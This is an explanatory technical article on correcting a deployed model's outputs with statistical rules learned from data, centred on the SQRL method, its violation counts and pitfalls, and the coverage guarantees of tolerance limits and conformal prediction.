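# Enforcing Rules Learned from Data on a Deployed Model's Outputs Without Retraining

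## Background: correcting a model in use with rules learned from data

Enforcing learned rules corrects the outputs of a machine-learning model that is already in use. The operator uses data to compute the limits within which a normal answer falls, compares each new answer with them, and changes answers that fall outside. In one example of the mistakes this targets, EfficientPS, a neural network that finds and labels objects in street photographs, drew a box as wide as the street and labelled it "car", though no car has that shape. Naik, Wu and colleagues (2023) open *Do Machine Learning Models Learn Statistical Rules Inferred from Data?* with this example and warn that such an error could make a self-driving vehicle halt abruptly. EfficientPS was among the best models on its benchmark, but an average score over many boxes hides a mistake like this one.

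In a moving vehicle, EfficientPS would be a deployed model, which is a trained model in use on new inputs. Inference time is the moment the model computes an output for a new input. The correct output is usually unknown at that moment, and nobody is there to check whether the box is right, but software can measure the box. Its height divided by its width is a statistic, which is any number computed from one or more outputs.

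Naik and colleagues calculated this ratio for the cars in the training part of KITTI, another collection of driving scenes, and cut off the lowest 1% and the highest 1% of the values. The remaining 98% run from 0.07 to 2.77. These two limits are quantile bounds. A quantile is the value below which a stated share of the data lies, and the bounds here are the 1% and 99% quantiles. The requirement that a box labelled "car" have a ratio between them is a statistical quantile rule. DebugML, the blog on which the same researchers explain their work, gives the general form:

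P(a ≤ φ(X) ≤ b) = 1 − δ

Here X is a data point, φ(X) is the statistic, a and b are the bounds, and δ is the share of exceptions, which is 0.02 for the cars. A violation occurs when an output's statistic falls outside its learned bounds, as with the street-wide box. Enforcement is any step at inference time that changes outputs so that they violate fewer rules. The car bounds are loose, since a box fourteen times as wide as it is high still passes. Added conditions can tighten them. For example, another rule from the same work requires a car box with a ratio between 1.16 and 1.53 to be between 12.8 and 423.81 pixels wide.

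Bounds describe the data they were learned from, and the data a model receives in use may differ. This difference is called distribution shift. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) defines it as a gap between the joint distribution of inputs and correct answers in training, p_S(x, y), and the one in deployment, p_T(x, y), and classifies shifts by which factor of the joint distribution changes. The type of shift affects whether a learned rule still holds. Rain changes the look of a photograph but not the shape of cars, so a bound on shape should still hold. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) gives a harder case, in which the class "car" consists mostly of sedans in training and mostly of trucks in use. The correct boxes then have different shapes, and bounds learned from sedans may reject many of them.

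### Why operators correct outputs instead of retraining

Retraining a faulty model on better examples is the obvious remedy, but it requires correct answers, which are rarely available for deployed systems. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, draws on three workshops and a review of 87 papers. It lists missing reference answers among the main barriers to checking a system in use, since they often come late, cost a lot or never come. An operator needs correct examples to learn a quantile bound but needs none afterwards.

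Retraining can also take too many resources. Naik and colleagues considered penalizing rule violations during training but judged this impractical for large models because their framework produces so many rules, close to 300,000 for one medical dataset. Many operators could not retrain anyway. A company that licenses a model may have neither its training data nor its training code, and participants in the NIST workshops complained that much of the information they needed was proprietary.

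Certification seems to be another reason to correct a model without retraining it, though a weaker one than one might expect. Under the EU's AI Act, as set out on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a high-risk system that has passed its conformity assessment needs a new one after a "substantial modification". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, replaced a different paragraph of that article and left this requirement in place. Retraining can plainly count as such a modification, but a correction that leaves the model unchanged possibly can too. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, proposes that official guidance treat reconfigured output filters and altered safety thresholds, along with fine-tuning, as changes that may affect compliance. In one of Schnurr's examples, a personnel department lowers the shortlist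 cut-off in a recruitment system through the vendor's own settings, which may change the risk even though the code and training data stay the same.

Describing a change in advance protects the operator. Schnurr explains that the Act's definition of a substantial modification covers only changes that the initial assessment did not foresee. Similarly, in the United States, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets a medical device manufacturer include planned modifications in its original submission and then make them without filing again for each one. An operator who wants to clip a certified model's outputs would therefore benefit from having the clipping assessed along with the model. Operators in Europe still have time to do this, since the high-risk obligations apply only from late 2027 or 2028.

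### What "without retraining" covers

"Without retraining" means that nobody fits the model again to labelled examples, though some of its parameters may still change. Some methods leave every parameter fixed and work on the model's outputs. *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* (2026) combines the outputs of several trained models and applies error-detection rules to them only at inference time. Other methods change a few parameters as they run. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) compares a fixed image classifier with three such procedures, each of which updates part of the model using the model's own predictions and statistics of the incoming batch. It uses the correct labels only to score the results. Naik and colleagues also change only a few parameters, those in the normalisation layers, to enforce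 their rules.

An operator can switch off a correction applied to a model's outputs and immediately have the original model back. Parameter updates, by contrast, accumulate from batch to batch, and *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* notes that adapting continually, or without access to the training data, raises the risk that the model drifts.

Methods that build the rules into training fall outside the definition, even when their aim is the same. *CG4AI* (2026) trains a group of new models and weights them so that their combined output meets the constraints without correction at inference time. *Pinet* (2025) trains the network with the correction built in. In one of its comparisons, this did about ten times better on its measure of solution quality than training without the correction and applying it only at the end, because the network had learned to adjust its outputs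 to suit the correction. This improvement is not available to an operator who cannot retrain the model.

There are five places at which an operator can step in:

- A single output can move to the nearest value that satisfies the rules, a step known as projection, or as clipping when it involves one number and one interval.
- Test-time adaptation adjusts some of the model's parameters on unlabelled inputs met in use, usually those of the normalisation layers, which rescale internal values and have few parameters of their own.
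- Many predictions can change together until they meet a batch-level constraint, such as a limit on the share of positive labels.
- Limits can apply inside the network, to its activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output.
- Where the output is a text made up of many statements, the operator can delete the doubtful ones and keep the rest.

### Learned rules and written rules

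People have long written rules for models to follow, such as that a mass cannot be negative or that a lender may not charge more than the legal maximum. These rules hold in all cases, so an output that breaks one is wrong or unlawful regardless of the data. A rule learned from data holds in most cases and by definition allows exceptions. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of road speeds, where 30 mph is likely and 300 mph is not. Because 300 mph is physically possible but unlike the speeds in the data, the system ranks suspicious labels by how unlikely they are instead of drawing a hard line.

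A rule learned from data can nearly match one set by experts. Naik and colleagues used hospital records to learn bounds of 3 and 15 for the Glasgow Coma Score, a measure of consciousness that doctors define as running from 3 to 15. But the rule as DebugML prints it requires a score strictly below 15, so it excludes the score of a fully alert patient, which the medical definition allows.

Naik and colleagues argue for accepting rules with exceptions because the alternatives do not scale. Experts may disagree about which measurements matter or where the limits lie, and strict logical constraints work poorly on noisy data. Somebody still has to choose the statistics, though. *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI* (2025) describes a similar division of labour for rules that detect a classifier's errors. People design the conditions that might signal a mistake, and an algorithm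 learns from data which of them to use.

The exceptions add up when there are many rules. Naik and colleagues used 252 for object detection, or 36 for each of seven classes. If each rule holds for 98% of correct boxes, a correct box breaks 0.72 rules on average (36 × 0.02), so even a detector that made no errors would regularly break rules. A violation is therefore evidence of an error, but not proof. For one rule relating the size of a pedestrian's box to its position in the picture, 92% of the predictions that violated it were errors. The other 8% were correct, and enforcing the rule could only have left them unchanged or made them worse.

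### Three promises that are easy to confuse

A method of this kind may come with any of three guarantees, none of which implies another: that its bounds hold on new data, that the corrected outputs satisfy those bounds, and that the corrected outputs are more accurate.

Coverage, the share of new correct answers that satisfy the bounds, measures how well the bounds describe new data. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) presents a method that learns, for each reading from a car's perception system, a set of possible true states, and then steers with the risky ones in mind. Its safety argument assumes full coverage, meaning that the set always contains the true state, but on test data the set contained it 91.2% of the time.

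Violation counts are a poor guide to coverage, because a badly fitting bound and a bad prediction can both produce violations. With rules learned on KITTI, EfficientPS averaged 7.80 violations per image on new KITTI pictures, 15.34 on Cityscapes, the dataset in the street-wide car example, and 16.21 on Cityscapes with simulated heavy rain. Naik and colleagues interpret the increase as growing inconsistency with the training data. This does not necessarily mean that the detector got worse, since its mean average precision, a standard score on which higher is better, was 44.23 on KITTI and 56.15 on Cityscapes. Rain then cut the score to 25.49 but added less than one violation per image. Scores from different datasets are not strictly comparable, and a detector that misses objects in the rain draws fewer boxes that could break a rule. Still, some of the increase in violations from KITTI to Cityscapes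 probably comes from bounds that fit KITTI's camera and streets better than those of Cityscapes.

Satisfying the bounds is the easiest property to guarantee. Projection guarantees it by construction, but *CG4AI* objects that this requires solving an optimisation problem for every new input. For one number and one interval, the problem takes two comparisons to solve. Test-time adaptation does not guarantee that the bounds are satisfied. Naik and colleagues removed 31.4% of the violations in the rainy scenes, which leaves more than two thirds in place.

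But an output can satisfy every rule and still be wrong. Suppose the street-wide box is 1,400 pixels wide and 60 high, a height-to-width ratio of about 0.04. Stretching it to a height of 98 pixels raises the ratio to 0.07, which satisfies the rule, but there is still no car there.

Accuracy has to be measured separately from rule violations, and the results vary. When Naik and colleagues filled gaps in hospital records, adaptation removed 68.7% of the violations and cut the mean squared error by about a third, from 0.0077 to 0.0052. In predicting heart disease, it removed 38.1% of the violations but barely changed the accuracy score, which went from 80.10 to 80.12. One method they tested for comparison, which trains the model on its own predictions without using the rules, raised the detector's score on KITTI from 44.23 to 44.62 but increased violations by 3.7%.

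The usual way of scoring object detections is part of the problem. It counts a detection as correct if the box overlaps the true one by more than about half and has the right label. By that standard, EfficientPS was correct when it drew a single "person" box around what was very nearly two people. The box violated a learned rule on the proportions of pedestrians, but narrowing it to one person would not have improved the score.

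## Turning data into rules

Naik and colleagues learned their bounds with a program called SQRL (Statistical Quantile Rule Learning). A person decides what to measure, and SQRL lists the possible rules and calculates the bounds for each.

### From a template to bounds

A person supplies the schema, a template that fixes the labels, the statistics, the form of the rule and the share of the data the rule must cover. For street scenes, the schema has seven labels, such as "car" and "person", and six statistics of a bounding box: height-to-width ratio, width, height, area, horizontal position of the centre and vertical position of the lower edge.

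SQRL then writes out every rule that fits the schema, leaving the limits blank. For example, one of these abstract rules requires the ratio to lie between two unspecified numbers if the label is "car". With m labels, n statistics and at most k statistics per rule, the work grows as m × nᵏ. In the street scenes, m is 7, n is 6 and k is 2, which gives 7 × 6² = 252, the number of rules SQRL produced. Allowing three statistics per rule would raise this to 1,512.

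The training data fill in the blanks. SQRL computes the statistic for the training examples, sorts the values and reads off the quantiles a and b that leave a share of δ/2 in each tail, where δ is the share of exceptions. Given 1,000 cars and a δ of 0.02, it would set aside the ten lowest and ten highest ratios, and the remaining values would run from a to b. (The paper prints the tail share as (1 − δ)/2, which would put 49% of the cars in each tail. DebugML has the correct figure, 1%.)

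Such a rule is always true of the training data because of how it is calculated. It may still be useless if the statistic varies widely, because the bounds will be so loose that hardly any prediction breaks them.

### Comparing the bounds with held-out data

Bounds can also reflect the accidents of one sample. SQRL therefore repeats the calculation on a validation set, which is data kept apart from the training data, and compares the two intervals by their Jaccard index. This is the length of their overlap divided by the length they span together:

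J = [min(b₁, b₂) − max(a₁, a₂)] / [max(b₁, b₂) − min(a₁, a₂)]

The training interval for the ratio of cars runs from 0.07 to 2.77. Suppose the validation interval ran from 0.09 to 2.60. The overlap would be 2.51 long and the span 2.70, so J would be 2.51 / 2.70, or 0.93. SQRL keeps a rule if J exceeds a threshold, 1 − ε, so it would keep this rule at a threshold of 0.9. If the validation interval ran from 0.40 to 1.90 instead, J would be 1.50 / 2.70, or 0.56, and SQRL would drop the rule.

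The printed algorithm for this filter compares the absolute value of J with the threshold, which a reimplementation should correct because J is negative when the intervals do not touch. For example, the intervals 0 to 1 and 9 to 10 give −0.8, so a rule with completely different bounds in the two datasets would pass at a threshold of 0.75.

The filter is also optional. Naik and colleagues used no validation set for object detection, so they applied all 252 rules without filtering them, including the one for the ratio of cars.

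### Kinds of rule

The ratio rule for cars is a two-sided rule about a single output. A one-sided rule sets only one limit, such as a minimum width.

A minibatch rule bounds a statistic computed over a batch of examples. Suppose half of all patients have heart disease. In random batches of 4,096 patients, the share with the disease would lie between about 48.2% and 51.8% in 98% of batches. With only 256 patients per batch, the range would widen to between 42.7% and 57.3%. A model that diagnosed heart disease in 60% of a 4,096-patient batch would break the rule, although no single diagnosis would look odd.

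Logical rules start from a statement about each example, such as "if the patient smokes, the patient has heart disease". That statement is false for many smokers, so SQRL puts bounds on how well smoking predicts the disease within a batch instead of requiring the statement to hold for every patient. It measures this with the F1 score, which combines the share of smokers who are ill with the share of ill patients who smoke. In a batch of 100 patients with 20 smokers and 50 ill patients, 12 of whom smoke, F1 is 2 × 12 / (20 + 50), or 0.34. If the score usually falls between 0.28 and 0.40, a batch of diagnoses with a score of 0.57 breaks the rule.

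In a neural rule, the statistic comes from a neural network, which need not be the model being corrected. FinBERT labels sentences from financial news as positive, negative or neutral. Naik and colleagues used two other models to score the same sentences for seven emotions and 19 topics. One of the resulting rules labels a sentence neutral if its "fitness and health" score is between 0.0204 and 0.0234 and its "news and social concern" score is between 0.0387 and 0.1408. FinBERT had labelled a sentence about a Finnish online department store as positive. The sentence scored 0.0210 and 0.077, so the rule correctly labelled it neutral.

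SQRL can make bounds conditional by pairing two statistics. It sorts the objects of a class into four groups by one statistic and learns separate 98% bounds on the other within each group. For the ratio and width of cars, this gives:

| Height-to-width ratio of the box | Allowed width in pixels |
|---|---|
| Below 0.81 | 20.22 to 1,655.17 |
| 0.81 to 1.16 | 14.4 to 614.24 |
| 1.16 to 1.53 | 12.8 to 423.81 |
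| 1.53 and above | 3.2 to 242.88 |

A square box 700 pixels on each side has a normal ratio for a car, but it is too wide for its shape, though the same width would be normal for a long, low box. The simple rule is still needed alongside the conditional one, because a street-wide box 1,400 pixels across would satisfy the limits in the top row, and only the rule on the ratio would catch it.

### Violations in existing models

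Naik and colleagues applied SQRL to five tasks and counted how often existing models broke the rules:

| Task | Rules mined | Rules kept | Unit checked | Average violations per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting heart disease | 292,129 | 400 | Batch of 4,096 patients | 389.29 |
| Classifying images | 73,032 | 340 | Batch of 256 images | 42.62 |
| Detecting objects in rain | 252 | 252 | One image | 16.21 |
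| Filling gaps in medical time series | 35 | 35 | One 48-hour hospital stay | 197.46 |
| Judging the sentiment of financial news | 7,878 | 158 | One sentence | 0.59 |

SQRL turned the 11 attributes in the heart disease records into 52 yes-or-no features, for example by dividing age into eight bands, and combined these features into formulas. It kept about one rule in 730. Naik and colleagues report using 67 training batches, so the bounds of these rules are rough. One per cent of 67 is less than one batch, which puts the bounds right beside the lowest and highest scores observed.

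Interpreting these counts requires an estimate of how many violations correct answers would produce. A 48-hour stay with 35 hourly measurements has 1,680 values. If 2% of correct values fall outside their bounds, a stay with no errors would produce at most about 34 violations. The model that fills the gaps produced 197, nearly six times as many, so its violations indicate a real fault.

The violation counts for object detection, which nearly double from KITTI to Cityscapes, are harder to interpret. Even a correct box breaks 0.72 rules on average, so a picture with eleven correct boxes would produce about eight violations, and a busier street would produce more. Five of the six statistics are measured in pixels, so a camera with a different resolution or mounting height would shift them even if every box were correct.

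### Whether a violation signals an error

The best evidence that violations reveal errors is the pedestrian rule on box size and position, where 92% of the violating predictions were wrong. Naik and colleagues found it by training a simple classifier to predict from the list of broken rules whether a detection was an error, and looking for the rules with the most weight, so the rule was selected for its strong link to errors. The figure does not show how often violations of the other 251 rules were errors, and the average could be much lower.

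Even 92% needs a comparison, namely how often the detector is wrong about pedestrians in general. *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI* works out the effect of deleting every prediction that meets a suspicious condition. Let P be the precision beforehand (the share of predictions that are right), v the share of predictions that meet the condition and e the share of those that are wrong. Precision then changes by

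[v / (1 − v)] × [e − (1 − P)]

Suppose 70% of the pedestrian boxes are right and 10% of the boxes break the rule. If e, the share of violators that are wrong, is 92%, deleting the violators raises precision by 6.9 percentage points, to 76.9%, and loses about 1% of the pedestrians the detector had found. If e were 30%, the detector's overall error rate, deleting them would leave precision unchanged, and if e were any lower, precision would fall.

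Replacing a flagged prediction is harder than deleting it. The same work proves that relabeling flagged predictions lowers the new label's precision if the relabeled predictions are correct less often than the predictions that already had that label.

Breaking a batch rule may even be a sign of good predictions. The heart disease model broke 97% of its rules in an average batch, where 2% would be normal, yet it was a reasonable classifier. Its AUC was about 80, meaning it ranked a random ill patient above a random healthy one about 80% of the time. One likely reason is that accurate predictions need not have the same statistics as the true labels. In the batch of 100 patients described above, 12 of the 20 smokers were ill. If nothing else distinguishes the smokers, the best policy is to diagnose all 20, which is right for 12 of them. With 50 diagnoses in total, F1 is 2 × 20 / (20 + 50), or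 0.57, which breaks the rule. Diagnosing 12 smokers at random would satisfy the rule but be right for only 10.4 of the 20 on average. Naik and colleagues describe these rules as mainly a measure of how consistent a batch of predictions is with the training data.

A violation can also mark a case that is unusual but correctly labelled. In *When Rule Violations Are Rare*, Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) trained a network to score how strongly an image breaks a rule that a person has supplied. The handwritten sevens that scored highest for being both a 1 and a 7 were correctly labelled, but had strokes like those of a 1.

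### Spurious and redundant rules

SQRL may learn spurious correlations, links that hold in the training data but have no reason to hold elsewhere. Naik and colleagues reply that a rule must be valid for 98% of the data, and that few spurious correlations are that consistent. For instance, many photographs of dogs are taken outdoors, but fewer than 98% are.

This reply works for a statement about single pictures, such as "a dog is outdoors", but not for batch rules, where the 98% refers to batches. Suppose 80% of dog pictures are outdoors. Then 98% of batches of 256 dog pictures would have an outdoor share between about 74% and 86%. A rule with those bounds meets the requirement, but it contains the correlation that the requirement was supposed to keep out. SQRL's rules for image classification are batch rules of this sort, built on features such as background and pose.

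A rule can also hold in nearly all the training data by coincidence, because of how the data were collected. In *Conformance Constraint Discovery*, Fariha, Tiwari and colleagues (2020) learned rules from records of daytime flights, for which arrival time minus departure time minus duration is close to zero. The rule fails for an overnight flight that leaves at 22:30, lasts 458 minutes and lands at 06:10, even though the record is correct. If the validation set also contained only daytime flights, comparing intervals would not expose the problem.

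Such a rule can be useful as a warning but cause errors when enforced. Fariha and colleagues used it to warn of errors by a model that predicted delays and had also been trained only on daytime flights. The warning worked well. The model's mean absolute error was 18.89 on new daytime flights and 80.54 on overnight ones, and in a sample of 1,000 flights, all those with strong violations also had large errors. But if an operator enforced the rule on a model that predicts arrival times, it would change a correct 06:10 into 30:08, which is not a time of day.

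The sentiment rule is similarly doubtful, because there is no obvious reason why a fitness score of about 2% should make a sentence about a shop neutral. SQRL tried 7,878 rules on that task, and in a search that large some will fit by chance. Validation removes many of these, but a person who reads the remaining rules may still reject some.

Redundancy is a smaller problem. Naik and colleagues found that up to 2% of the validated rules were redundant in the two tasks with logical rules, and they report none in object detection. No object detection rule repeats another, but a box's ratio and area both depend on its width and height, so one badly drawn box can break many rules at once. Broken rules therefore can't be counted as independent signs of error.

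### Other ways to learn rules

SQRL depends on a person to think of the right statistics. Fariha and colleagues automated this step for tables of numbers. Their method uses principal component analysis, which finds weighted sums of the columns and ranks them by how much they vary. They showed that the sums that vary least make better rules than the ones analysts usually keep, which vary most, because a nearly constant sum has tight bounds. They set the bounds four standard deviations either side of the mean. If the values follow a normal distribution, about 0.01% fall outside, compared with 2% for SQRL, so false alarms should be rarer.

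The resulting rules can be hard to read. On the flight data, the method found that 0.7 × arrival − 0.7 × departure − 0.14 × duration − 0.07 × distance is close to zero. This combines two sensible rules: a flight's duration is the time between departure and arrival, and a plane takes about 0.12 minutes to fly a mile.

Language models can now propose rules from the meaning of the columns. In *Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents*, Zhao, Guan and Liu (2026) gave a model column descriptions and 100 sample rows and asked it for rules that a program can check, for example that delivery cannot precede the order. The program tests each rule on the whole table and rejects it if it fails on more than 0.5% of the rows it applies to. The program then shows the model up to 20 of the rows that broke the rule, and the model may revise it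 three times. A rule about which categories can occur together must also apply to at least 0.5% of the table, which guards against patterns that rest on a handful of rows.

With GPT-5.6 Luna, this procedure detected violations of such category rules in held-out rows with 98.7% accuracy, compared with 72.1% for a single prompt. Zhao and colleagues caution that agreement with a table does not prove that a rule makes sense, and that learned rules may encode historical biases and need review by someone who knows the field.

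Other systems learn from more than one table. *Auto-Test* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) uses statistical tests on large collections of tables to learn rules that apply to new spreadsheets without an expert. Each rule specifies when it applies and what to flag. One rule applies if at least 90% of a column's entries are within a distance of 1.1 from "seattle", as measured by a language model, and it flags entries more than 1.4 away. Entries between the two distances aren't flagged, which protects names that are merely uncommon. A looser version, which requires only 80% of entries to be within 1.2 and flags those more than 1.35 away, has an estimated confidence of 0.88 instead of 0.93.

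SQRL learns what correct answers look like, but a system can also learn directly from a model's mistakes. *Error Detection and Correction for Interpretable Mathematics in Large Language Models* (2025) does this for equations written by language models. People write candidate conditions, and labelled results determine which ones become rules. A threshold limits how many correct answers the chosen rules may wrongly flag. The system then prompts the language model to try again, with a description of the rules it broke. Unlike SQRL, this approach ties each rule to actual errors, but it needs examples of the model's mistakes.

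Errors can be found without hard bounds. In 2022 Kang and colleagues ranked model predictions from five driving scenes by how unlikely their values were, such as an odd volume for a car's box. They first removed the errors that hand-written checks could find. Of the ten most suspicious remaining predictions, 82% were wrong, compared with 42% when they picked predictions by model uncertainty. Some of the errors had a model confidence as high as 95%. An auditor can work down a ranked list, but an operator who wants to correct outputs automatically still needs a bound to move them to.

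## What a learned bound says about new cases

SQRL set its limits on the height-to-width ratio of cars to include 98% of the cars in KITTI's training images. An operator also needs to know the bound's coverage, which is the share of new correct answers that satisfy it. Statisticians can work out what coverage to expect without knowing how the data are distributed, as long as new cases resemble the old ones.

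The formal version of this condition is exchangeability, which means that the old and new data, taken together, are equally likely to appear in any order (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*). Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, and so are random draws without replacement from a finite pool. All the calculations below assume exchangeability. Coverage can be much lower on shifted data or within a subgroup of the cases.

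### Tolerance limits

The basic result comes from industrial quality control. Walter Shewhart wanted to make guarantees about mass-produced parts, and in 1941 the statistician Samuel Wilks showed how to do so from a sample. The guarantee uses two tolerance limits, which are values picked from the sorted sample. Kirkpatrick, a statistician at the manufacturer Bendix, defines the interval between them as the range from the rth smallest value to the sth largest.

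A sample of n values divides the number line into n + 1 gaps. If there are no ties, a new value is equally likely to fall into any of them. The interval contains n + 1 − r − s of the gaps, so

average coverage = (n + 1 − r − s) / (n + 1)

With 500 values, the interval from the 5th smallest to the 5th largest covers 491/501, or 98.0%, on average.

A particular sample's coverage may be above or below this average. If the values are independent draws from a continuous distribution, coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − r − s and r + s, whatever the shape of the data. The shape doesn't matter because replacing each value with the share of the population below it preserves the order and makes the values uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Coverage is then the distance between two of them. For the 500 values, the standard deviation of coverage is about 0.6 percentage points.

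| Values in sample | Interval | Average coverage | Standard deviation (points) | Chance that coverage is below 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | Full range | 97.1% | 2.0 | 40% |
| 99 | Full range | 98.0% | 1.4 | 20% |
| 500 | 5th smallest to 5th largest | 98.0% | 0.6 | 7% |
| 2,000 | 20th smallest to 20th largest | 98.0% | 0.3 | 0.2% |

With fewer than 99 values, even the full observed range covers less than 98% of new values on average. SQRL can easily run into this limit because its conditional rules split each class into four groups. A class with 300 boxes would have about 75 per group, and the full range of 75 values covers 97.4% of new values on average.

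The usual software also makes the bounds slightly too narrow. Naik and colleagues computed theirs with the percentile function in numpy, a Python library. By default, that function puts the 1% and 99% points of 500 values almost exactly at the 6th smallest and 6th largest, so the bounds cover 97.6% of new cases on average rather than 98%.

The heart disease rules have a more serious problem because their bounds come from batches that share patients. With 67 batches, numpy's limits fall between the two most extreme scores at each end, so average coverage would be between 94.1% and 97.1% if the batches were independent. But each batch has 4,096 patients and the training set has only about 45,500, so a typical patient appears in about six batches. The batches therefore resemble each other more than they resemble a batch of new patients, which probably makes the bounds narrower still.

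Many statistics are whole numbers, such as widths in pixels or coma scores, so ties are common. Ties can only raise the coverage of an interval that includes its endpoints. If the rule excludes an endpoint, as the printed rule for the Glasgow Coma Score excludes 15, coverage can fall far below the value the formula gives.

### Split conformal prediction

Tolerance limits describe where correct answers lie. Split conformal prediction uses the same counting argument to describe how far a model's predictions are from the correct answers. It needs calibration data, which are examples with known answers that played no part in training the model. In its simplest form, for a model f that predicts a number, it works as follows:

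1. For each of the n calibration examples, compute the error Sᵢ = |yᵢ − f(xᵢ)|, where yᵢ is the correct answer.
2. Sort the errors and let q be the kth smallest, where k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up, and α is the acceptable share of misses.
3. For a new input x, report the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

If old and new examples are exchangeable, the interval contains the correct answer with probability at least 1 − α. If there are no ties, this probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so the interval is not overly conservative.

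Suppose a model predicts heart rates and the operator has 500 calibration examples. For α = 0.02, k is 0.98 × 501 rounded up, or 491. If the 491st smallest error is 12 beats per minute, a prediction of 80 becomes an interval from 68 to 92. The new error is equally likely to take any of the 501 ranks, and the interval contains the correct answer when the rank is 491 or lower, so the probability is again 491/501. With fewer than 49 examples, k would exceed n, and no finite interval could provide the guarantee.

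The guarantee needs no assumption about the model. A poor model makes large errors on the calibration data, so its intervals are wide. The calibration data must be separate from the training data, because a model's errors are usually smaller on examples it was trained on than on new ones. But SQRL can learn its bounds from the model's own training set, because they are bounds on the correct answers, such as the width of a car, which don't depend on the model.

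An interval centred on a prediction always contains that prediction, so it can't reveal a violation. But Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the procedure works with any score chosen in advance, not just the size of the error. One of their examples starts from a rough interval and uses the signed distance to its nearer end as the score. Calibration then widens or narrows the interval.

An operator can treat a learned rule the same way. The score for a car with ratio φ would be the larger of 0.07 − φ and φ − 2.77, which is negative when the car satisfies the rule. Suppose the operator labels 500 cars in a new city, and the 491st smallest score is 0.05. Moving both limits outward by 0.05 gives a range of 0.02 to 2.82, which will cover at least 98% of that city's cars on average, even though the original limits came from elsewhere.

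### A guarantee on average and a guarantee for the data at hand

These guarantees average over both the examples the operator collects and the case that comes next. But an operator collects calibration data once and then uses the same bounds for thousands of cases. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the standard guarantee controls only the mean of the Beta distribution of coverage, while the lower tail determines how often a calibration sample gives low coverage. With the 500 values above, coverage is below 98% in 46% of samples and below 97% in 7%.

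Statisticians have long distinguished between two kinds of guarantee. An early report by Proschan separates intervals that contain a stated share of the population on average from intervals that contain at least that share in a stated proportion of repeated samples.

An operator who wants the stronger guarantee must accept wider bounds. With 500 values, the interval from the 2nd smallest to the 2nd largest covers at least 98% of the population in 99% of samples. Its average coverage is 99.2%, so it will miss some errors that the narrower interval would catch. In split conformal prediction, using the 496th smallest error instead of the 491st achieves at least 98% coverage in 97% of samples. A small sample may not support the stronger guarantee even when the interval spans all its values. The full range of 99 values covers 98% on average, but an operator needs 236 values for the full range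 to cover at least 98% in 95% of samples.

These figures come from the exact Beta distribution, which most statistical software can compute. There is also a simpler formula, but it is too loose to be useful for 98% bounds. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) credits Vladimir Vovk with establishing a bound of this type for split conformal prediction in 2012. In the version given by Angelopoulos and colleagues, the chance that coverage falls short of its target by Δ or more is at most exp(−2nΔ²). With 500 values and a shortfall of one percentage point, the formula gives an upper limit of 90%, while the true chance is 7%.

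The stronger guarantee requires independent draws, because exchangeability is enough for average coverage but not for the Beta distribution. Suppose a fleet has 501 cars and an operator measures 500 of them, chosen at random. The 501 values are exchangeable, so the interval has a 98% chance of containing the last car's value. Once the operator has measured the 500, however, the interval either contains that value or doesn't, so coverage is either 100% or zero. Boxes from street scenes are often not independent, since the same parked car may appear in many frames, and a thousand boxes from a few drives may hold much less information than a thousand unrelated boxes.

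Measuring coverage on a finite set of labelled test cases adds noise. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that the measured coverage follows a Beta-binomial distribution, which is wider than the Beta distribution. For bounds learned from 500 values and tested on 200, the standard deviation grows from 0.6 to 1.2 points, so a measured coverage of 97% would not be a reason to discard the bounds.

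### Many rules at once

A bound with 98% coverage rarely rejects a correct answer, but many such bounds together often do. SQRL has 36 detection rules per class, so if each has 98% coverage, a perfectly drawn box still breaks 0.72 of them on average.

This average holds however the rules are related, but the share of correct boxes that break at least one rule depends on how much the exceptions overlap. That share would be 2% if the same boxes broke every rule, 52% if the rules were independent, and 72% if no box broke more than one. SQRL's rules share measurements, so some unusual but correct boxes probably break many rules at once, which would put the true share below 52%.

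We should therefore compare a model's violations with the number the true labels would produce, not with zero. The simplest way to get this number is to apply the rules to the true labels of the same images. This accounts for overlap between rules and for bounds that don't fit the new data. Naik and colleagues tabulate violations only for predictions. Cityscapes has labels, so counting the violations in its true boxes could show how many of the detector's 15.34 violations per image come from the detector and how many from bounds learned on KITTI.

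The same number shows when enforcement has gone far enough. In the hospital records, adaptation removed 68.7% of the 197 violations per stay, leaving about 62. Correct values would produce at most about 34, so there was still room for improvement. A method that reduced the count to zero would have to change some correct values.

An operator who wants 98% of correct boxes to pass all 36 rules can allow fewer exceptions to each rule. The Bonferroni correction, a standard adjustment for multiple tests, divides the acceptable share of exceptions by the number of rules, which here gives 0.02/36, or 0.056% per rule. Even the full observed range stays within this limit on average only if it comes from at least 3,599 boxes. A conditional rule has a separate range for each of its four groups, so it needs about 14,400 boxes of the class.

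Split conformal prediction is a less demanding alternative, with the number of broken rules as the score. The operator takes 500 correct boxes that SQRL did not use to learn the bounds and counts how many rules each one breaks. If the 491st smallest count is six, the operator flags only boxes that break more than six rules. On average, at least 98% of new correct boxes will then pass, no matter how the rules overlap. However, a box that badly breaks a single rule will also pass.

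### Choosing the best rules from a large pool

SQRL kept 400 of the 292,129 rules it mined for heart disease. Selecting rules this way can make the stated coverage wrong, even if it was right for every rule beforehand, because a rule may look good by chance.

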